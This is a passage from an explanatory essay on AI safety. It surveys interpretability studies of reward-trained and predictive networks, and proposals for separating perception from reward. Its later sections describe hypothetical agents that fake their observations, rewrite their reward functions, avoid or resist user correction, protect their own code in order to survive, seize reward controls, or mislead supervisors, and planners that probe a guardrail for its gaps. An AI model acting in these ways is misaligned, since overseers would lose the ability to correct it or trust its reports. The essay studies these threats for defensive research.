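Ruthenis has since stopped relying on finding a readable world model inside a trained network. The 2025 *Research Agenda* says that neural networks may contain neat structures, but that we lack the "key" for deciphering them. It proposes searching instead for the shortest description of the world in a language people can already read, such as Python.

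### Readable features in a reward-trained agent

If reward made features unreadable, a network trained on reward alone should be hard to interpret. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined such a network, which they trained with PPO for about two billion steps on CoinRun, the game with a coin at the end of each level.

To find out what the network perceived, they measured how much each part of a hidden layer's activity contributed to the value estimate. Their method, integrated gradients, raises the activity $a$ from zero to its actual level and adds up the effect on the value $F$ along the way:

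$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Suppose the value is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, so it equals 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient would attribute 6 to each, or 12 in total. Integrated gradients attributes 3 to each, which adds up to the correct total of 6.

Hilton and colleagues then grouped these contributions into a few features and looked at the parts of the screen that activated each feature most. The features included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The network learned a coin feature even though it had seen coins only at the end of levels. Langosco and colleagues' agents, which ignored coins that had moved, had also seen coins only there in training. They may therefore have perceived the coin without valuing it, although a different network could have learned different features.

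The method also exposed mistakes. The network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, which briefly raised its estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%. Another time, it mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Because one mistake raised the estimate and the other lowered it, they look more like ordinary errors than wishful perception.

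To check that the network used these features, Hilton and colleagues edited its weights to block the buzzsaw feature from later layers. The agent then lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. This is strong evidence that they had named the feature correctly and that the agent used it. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that they had not found.

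### Varied levels and readable features

CoinRun generates its levels at random, and Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents trained on many levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that features tend to become interpretable if and only if the training examples vary enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the rules of the game. Consistent with the hypothesis, the interpretable features detected objects, while features in earlier and later layers were hard to decipher.

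They tested the hypothesis by training networks on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features per network without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table shows the average results for each number of levels.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
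| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

A network trained on 100 levels can memorise how long each one takes. Its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of a level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. With more levels, memorising stops working, and the network has to recognise coins and hazards wherever they appear.

The ratings were subjective, and they ranged from 4% to 53% for the networks trained on 100 levels. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the value estimates, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

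The results show that reward-trained features can be readable and suggest that variety helps. But because every network in the experiment learned from the same reward by the same method, the results can't show that the training signal makes no difference. Hilton and colleagues list adding predictive training as an open question. A predictive network might also memorise 100 levels, or having to predict every part of the screen might force it to represent the objects even with so few levels.

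### Human concepts in chess programs

AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess without human games. Its network learned to predict the winner and the moves its own search would favour, not what it would observe next. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the network had still developed concepts that human players use.

They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, using the activity at each layer and at many points in training. Some of the concepts were simple, such as having two bishops. Others came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written rules for scoring things like king safety. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

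Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the raw board. After ten layers, a probe explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and probes for this became more accurate in later layers. Probes for some pawn concepts failed. For a few other concepts, including threats, accuracy peaked in early layers and then dropped, so probing only the last layer would have missed them.

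In all 12 of the extreme cases where a probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately, but the network apparently included them.

McGrath and colleagues caution that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and that their results don't show what AlphaZero uses. It is difficult to test this by changing one concept on the board, because other concepts can change with it. For example, if the opponent's queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

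Later studies looked for concepts that humans don't already have. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) searched AlphaZero's activity for directions linked to its plans, and kept those that contained information missing from human games and helped another AI system learn. Four grandmasters studied example positions and afterwards found AlphaZero's moves more often. People can therefore learn from a feature that had no name, but an interpreter who searched only for familiar concepts would have missed it.

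The names people give to parts of a network can also fit badly. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program trained in much the same way. They approximated its layers with networks in which only a few features are active at once. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same thing. Features extracted from the feed-forward layers averaged 4.15, while the program's individual neurons averaged 2.05, so how readable a network seems depends partly on the tool used to interpret it.

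Lin and colleagues also checked the names they gave features against the rules of chess. One feature seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. That description was correct for 67% of the feature's activations, but the feature was active for only 10% of such threats.

A feature can affect the program's choice without deciding it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move Leela would have chosen at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The program still represented the moves that would follow, and disrupting those representations made the winning move less likely, but its later layers favoured safer play. When the researchers shifted the program's internal activity away from safer play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

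### Reading the states of world models

The chess programs show that training to win can produce recognisable concepts. To find out whether training to predict does better, researchers need to examine predictive models in the same way. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to predict the screen in Breakout and Pong.

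In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS accounted for 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position, while probes on the raw pixels failed to find the ball. Both sets of probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, so those two results are weak evidence of what the model learned. Breakout doesn't generate new levels as CoinRun does, so decodable features evidently don't require that variety. The diversity hypothesis could still hold, because it concerns whether people can understand a network's own features, not whether a probe can find a feature chosen in advance.

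Xinyu Zhang also pushed IRIS's activity along the directions that the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses these features. But a large enough push in almost any direction might change the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. A stronger test would check whether pushing the "ball further left" direction makes the model predict a ball further left. It could also change the representation once and track how the model's later predictions develop, which *RolloutFaith* (2026) says earlier evaluations didn't do.

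Researchers usually fit a probe only after the network has finished training, because training the network against the probe's output can make that output less trustworthy.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, 2026) come close to comparing predictive and reward-trained encoders directly. They trained three world models on simple control tasks. DreamerV3 learns from both images and reward. TD-MPC2 learns from reward but doesn't reconstruct images. LeWM, a joint-embedding model, learns without reward, only by predicting its own next representation.

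They probed each model for positions and velocities, then ran it forward on a recorded series of actions. At each step, they compared the predicted representation $\hat{z}$ with the representation $z$ that the encoder produced from the real observations:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert z - \bar{z} \rVert^2}$$

This consistency score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average representation $\bar{z}$. The table gives the results for balancing a pole from images. The decoding error is a percentage of the error made by a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

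| Model | Learns from reward | Error in decoding velocity | Consistency after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | yes | 9.5% | 0.64 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 11.5% | 0.30 |
| LeWM | no | 10.2% | 0.97 |

Velocity was about equally easy to decode from all three. The reward-free model was much better at predicting its own later representations, so a probe fitted to real situations is more likely to work on its predictions, which should make them easier to interpret. But it controlled the pole poorly from images, scoring 151, compared with 757 when it received the true positions and velocities.

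Factors other than reward could also explain the difference in consistency. LeWM received larger images and learned from a fixed set of recordings, half of which came from a policy that TD-MPC2 had trained on reward. Its probe could also use three successive representations, which makes velocity easier to decode.

Models with similar probe scores can also differ greatly in how useful they are for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared LeWM with three variants trained on additional objectives, on the PushT task. Probes accounted for 89% or 90% of the variation in the task's state for all four models, but the models' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The information was equally easy to decode, but some models organised it in a way that was much more useful for planning.

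Lindsay and colleagues' earlier experiment with the virtual rat was better designed to isolate the training signal, because every network had the same architecture. But it compared the networks' activity patterns without testing whether people could name the features. To test this directly, researchers could train one world model with the reward gradient and another without it, on the same recordings. They could then probe both models, edit the features they found, and ask people to name those features without telling them which model each came from.

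## Does separating perception from reward make an agent safer?

If researchers trained an agent's encoder on prediction alone and had a way of reading it that they trusted, they would know what the agent perceives, and reward could not have directly distorted that perception. The agent could still use its accurate picture of the world to cheat.

In the grades example, training changes the encoder until bad grades look good, without the agent choosing this. But an agent that reads its report card perfectly might still decide to forge a better one. Stopping the gradient between the reward and the encoder prevents the misreading, but it doesn't prevent the forgery, because forging is an action and reward still trains the policy that chooses actions.

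Researchers call both of these wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) traces the idea to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their brains. The rats could get reward this way without misperceiving anything.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave forgery a precise form. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

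$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is the program it has chosen for that step. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest alone. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

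$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

For an agent that expects 0.5 from honest work, this is about 0.67. Accurate perception makes matters worse, because an agent that perceives its situation well becomes more certain that the box exists. It also still receives accurate information about everything except its reward.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes programs the box to show the goal achieved. An agent that earns utility for correct predictions programs the box to show something predictable. Both stop observing the world as a result. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it programmed.

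The prediction-seeking agent shows that separation has to work in both directions, with reward kept out of the encoder's training and prediction error kept out of the policy's. Prediction error is a safe training signal for an encoder that doesn't control its inputs. If the same error also trains the policy, the agent can reduce it by seeking observations that are easy to predict.

These agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power, and some of Ring and Orseau's claims rest on informal arguments. But real agents may well have access to something like a delusion box. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game, who can affect the game only through the controller, with an agent made of the same kind of parts as the world around it. A stopped gradient is a line in a training program, and a robot with access to the computer could change that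 line, the encoder or the camera.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. A reinforcement learning agent that already gets the maximum reward from its box only has to protect the code that lets it keep using the box. They argue that, in a simple case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

### Where the incentive comes from

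*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to locate these incentives. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have an incentive to influence something for the sake of reward only if arrows lead from one of its decisions to that thing, and from there to a reward. Such a path makes the incentive possible but not certain.

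Three paths matter here:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2 \qquad A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

On the left-hand path, the action $A_1$ changes the state of the world $S_2$ and so earns the reward $R_2$, as the designer intended. On the middle path, it changes the settings of the reward function, $\Theta^R_2$. On the right-hand path, it changes how the sensors work, $\Theta^O_2$, and so changes the observation $O_2$ that the reward function receives. A standard agent takes whichever path yields the most reward, and an accurate encoder doesn't block any of them.

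Everitt and colleagues illustrate the middle path with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designer wants diamonds, but the settings start reversed, with $\theta_d = -1$ and $\theta_r = 1$. The agent can flip either setting by standing on a tile, and a user will correct both if the agent walks past. Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. The table gives the reward per step once the objects are in place.

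| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Value under its current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond setting, then gather everything | 3 | 1 |
| Visit the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard agent flips the setting, but an agent that judges every imagined future by its current reward function sees no benefit in doing so and gathers the rocks. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. However, judging futures this way also gives the agent a reason to avoid the user, because the user's correction would make its future self work against its present aims.

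Everitt and colleagues propose having the agent plan as though its reward function will never change. The agent then predicts that it will keep gathering rocks after meeting the user, so it has no incentive to avoid the meeting. But it also has no incentive to seek correction, and it may leave itself badly placed to pursue a new goal. The argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, the agent might have an incentive to change it to look more cooperative.

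### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Protecting the reward function doesn't stop an agent from feeding it false observations. In a second version of the task, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. The agent can add up to four fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping little pictures onto a camera lens.

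Hibbard's solution is to compute the reward from the agent's world model. Suppose the agent tapes up four pictures and looks at four empty squares of the goal area. A reward based on the image is 4. But a good world model includes the taping and predicts that the "diamonds" will move with the camera, so it represents the area as empty, and a reward based on the model is 0. The agent has to move a real diamond to get any reward. Hibbard thinks his own motives work this way. His model of the world predicts that drug addiction would destroy things he cares about now, so the promised pleasure doesn't tempt him.

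Basing reward on the agent's beliefs makes separation necessary, because such a reward is internal, and Byrnes expects perception to become wishful when reward is internal. If the world model were trained to maximise this reward, it could learn to represent diamonds everywhere. Separation therefore doesn't remove the incentive to fake observations by itself, but it protects the belief-based reward that does.

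The diagrams show another problem with basing reward on an agent's beliefs. An agent that foresees changes to its world model has a reason to prevent them, because the reward function might assign different rewards to the new model's representations. The agent might therefore avoid learning. Planning as though the world model will stay the same removes this incentive too.

The reward function must also read the world model correctly. Suppose an agent earns reward whenever its coin feature is active. Even if reward was never used to train its encoder, the agent could seek out shapes like the one that Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun network misidentified as a coin. Hibbard accepts that his proposal needs an accurate model, but notes that an agent without one would make simpler mistakes, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair.

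### Letting the predictor know the plan

The pictures on the lens don't make the world model wrong about the world, because it has a record of the agent's actions. Demski has suggested more generally that the epistemic part of an agent should have access to what the instrumental part is doing. Its predictions can then take the instrumental part's plans into account.

In Byrnes's example of the fifty stories about violent socialists, a predictor that knew the search terms would learn much less from the stories, because the same search would have found fifty whether such violence was common or rare. This partly resolves Demski's own worry about the split. An agent can choose what to look at according to its goals without distorting what it concludes, provided that the predictor knows how the choice was made.

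Demski adds the condition that the hardware and input channels must remain intact. Otherwise, an agent could still mislead its predictor by giving it a false record of the agent's actions. Also, even a predictor that accounted for how its evidence was selected would still lack the missing evidence, so it would remain uncertain about most socialists.

### Reward as a message

Diamonds are easy to specify, but for most tasks designers can't write down exactly what they want, so an agent has to infer it from the rewards it receives. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an idealised agent can never tell whether its goal is the reward signal itself or what the signal is meant to represent.

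Suppose people send a robot a high reward whenever the kitchen is clean. Its experience fits the explanation that they want a clean kitchen, but it fits equally well with the explanation that what matters is the sending of the reward. When an agent confuses a coin with the end of a level, a designer can separate the two by moving the coin and rewarding only the coin. A designer can't separate the robot's two explanations this way, because the robot would learn about any correction through another reward. If it took over the controls that send the reward as an experiment, it would receive a high reward, just as the second explanation predicts.

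Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 0.6 under either explanation, while seizing the controls is worth 1 if the reward itself matters and 0 if the kitchen does. The robot should seize the controls if it thinks the probability that the reward itself matters is above 0.6. Better eyesight wouldn't change that probability, because the robot already knows what the kitchen looks like and is uncertain about what people meant.

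Turner and Byrnes would reply that reward needn't become a trained agent's goal. As a safeguard, Byrnes suggests finding the concept of the reward signal in an AI's world model and fixing its value at zero. That would require a very reliable way of reading the model, and the AI might have several concepts that serve the same purpose.

Cohen and colleagues discuss five other approaches and have concerns about each. Designers could make the agent care only about the near future, train it to imitate people, or make it averse to risk. They could use quantilization, in which the agent chooses at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. Or they could use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour.

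Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of this last approach, in which the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about a goal it can't change. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no reason to corrupt the evidence, but it may have a reason to seek more evidence than people want to give, for instance by interrogating them. The designers must specify how the evidence relates to the goal, because the agent never observes the intended reward and can't learn the relationship from experience. If the designers get this relationship wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

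In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy surveyed existing proposals and concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of capability. Everitt and colleagues have since shown which assumptions would remove particular incentives, but they left others to turn the resulting designs into practical algorithms and test them.

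### A separate signal for speech

An agent can also tamper with what people believe. Byrnes imagines an AI trying to invent a better solar panel while answering its supervisor's questions. If a single reward trains everything it does, it may learn to say whatever helps the project, even if it is misleading. He would give the part that chooses words its own training signal, based only on clear and honest communication. He models this on his songbird, which has separate rewards.

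Byrnes offers this as a direction rather than a worked-out plan. One commenter doubted that engineers could copy the songbird, since evolution tuned the balance between competing drives over millions of birds, in an environment that changed slowly. Byrnes agreed that the approach might fail. He expects the parts of an advanced AI to conflict in any case, and suggests making it hard for the planning part to learn how the speaking part works, so that the planner would need a complicated hacking project to manipulate what the AI says.

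The reward for honesty also has to come from someone who can recognise honesty. If listeners rate answers without checking them, training will reward sounding honest, much as approval rewarded the shopping assistants that claimed products had features they lacked. Even a perfectly honest speaker depends on what the planner has found out. If the planner never tests whether the solar panel catches fire, the speaker can truthfully say that it knows of no danger.

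### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) takes separation further by proposing an AI with no goals. This "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It could help researchers, or act as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

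In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, published a formal safety case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It describes a predictor that learns to estimate the probability that any given statement is true. Before training, another program rewrites most text as a record of who said what. For example, "This phone supports 5G" becomes "the shop claimed that this phone supports 5G". Whether the phone really supports 5G is a separate, hidden fact. The predictor has to estimate it because it helps to explain the shop's claim, the data sheet and the customers' complaints. The predictor can therefore learn that shops exaggerate without copying the habit.

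The other main requirement, which they call consequence invariance, is that nothing in training may depend on what happens as a result of the predictor's answers. One way to arrange this uses a stopped gradient:

$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};\, D) + J_{\text{future}}(Q_{\text{future}};\, \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}}))$$

Here $J$ is the error that training reduces, $Q_{\text{past}}$ is the set of beliefs that explain the data $D$, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ is the set of predictions about what will happen next. Errors about the future can improve the predictions but can't change the explanations. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet shown that this arrangement meets their strictest definition of consequence invariance.

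Ordinary code outside the predictor decides what to do with its answers. The code withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. On this scale, a rise in risk from 0.01% to 0.02% counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%.

The safety case centres on a bound:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

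Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised predictors at each level of error will be dangerous. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply it by. If the fraction were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument depends on whether both numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

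Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny, because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a fraction of $10^{-20000}$ would make all 10,000. The theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

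But that number depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. If 1% of predictors had a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise growing emotional dependence, then that 1% could make all 10,000 mistakes. Neural networks reuse the same features for many inputs, so shared blind spots seem much more likely than independent errors. The argument for consequence invariance is stronger than the argument for this estimate, because consequence invariance removes a known incentive whatever the starting fraction is.

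The predictor might also contain information that its answers don't reveal. The design requires it to state its reasoning as claims with consistent probabilities, which should expose some hidden beliefs, but not those that can't be put into words. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. That seems doubtful for a guardrail, since it won't block a danger it doesn't report.

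### Planners, prophecies and costs

A planner can still use an honest predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. A short program can also turn the predictor into part of an agent by querying it about thousands of plans and carrying out the most promising one.

A planner can also search for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in a thousand. A planner that submits 10,000 harmful plans will get about ten through, even though the predictor has no hidden goals. The safety case explicitly leaves out agents built on top of the predictor.

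In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic argued that the distinction between reinforcement learning and a Scientist AI breaks down at high levels of capability. Someone replied that, even so, the more training depends on outcomes, the more likely it is to produce a dangerous agent. Both could be right, in which case separating perception from reward would lower the risk but not make it negligible.

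Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose an AI publicly forecasts the chance that a bank will fail. If it announces a low chance, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it announces a high chance, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate once announced, but their average squared errors would be 0.0475 and 0.0099. Training the AI on the outcomes of its own announcements would push it towards causing the bank run, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict.

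Consequence invariance is meant to block this. The predictor trains on a fixed set of past data, and code outside it chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit rules, such as preferring the safer one. The 2025 proposal also includes asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist. However, one version's forecasts may affect the data used to train the next. If developers also kept whichever version users liked best, they would again be selecting for consequences, even if they had trained each version carefully.

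LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the Scientist AI design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But an accurate system can still be less useful, for instance if it often withholds answers. The probabilities it aims for are also usually infeasible to calculate exactly. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that the new architecture need not cost more than current ones. He also believes that an extended version can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics reply that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because matching the leading models is expensive and those models are improving fast.

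LawZero has not yet tested the safety case's main assumptions in a working system. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a more modest role, as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls.

The table sorts the failures by how much separation does about them.

| Failure | Effect of separation | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward trains the encoder to misreport the world | Prevented | The agent must be unable to edit the encoder |
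| The agent's choices give it one-sided evidence | Reduced if the predictor knows how the agent chose | Evidence from places the agent avoids |
| The agent misleads people to get its way | Reduced if speech has its own training signal | Someone who can check its answers |
| A predictor acquires goals of its own | Probably reduced | Tests for shared blind spots |
| A predictor makes its own forecasts come true | Reduced if training ignores their effects | Rules for choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts |
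| The agent fakes its observations | Untouched | A reward based on protected beliefs |
| The agent changes its reward function | Untouched | Planning by the current function, as though it will never change |
| The agent learns the wrong goal | Untouched, though possibly easier to correct | Training in which the right and wrong goals conflict |
| Someone uses accurate predictions to cause harm | Untouched, and better predictions may make it easier | Limits on who can use the predictor and for what |
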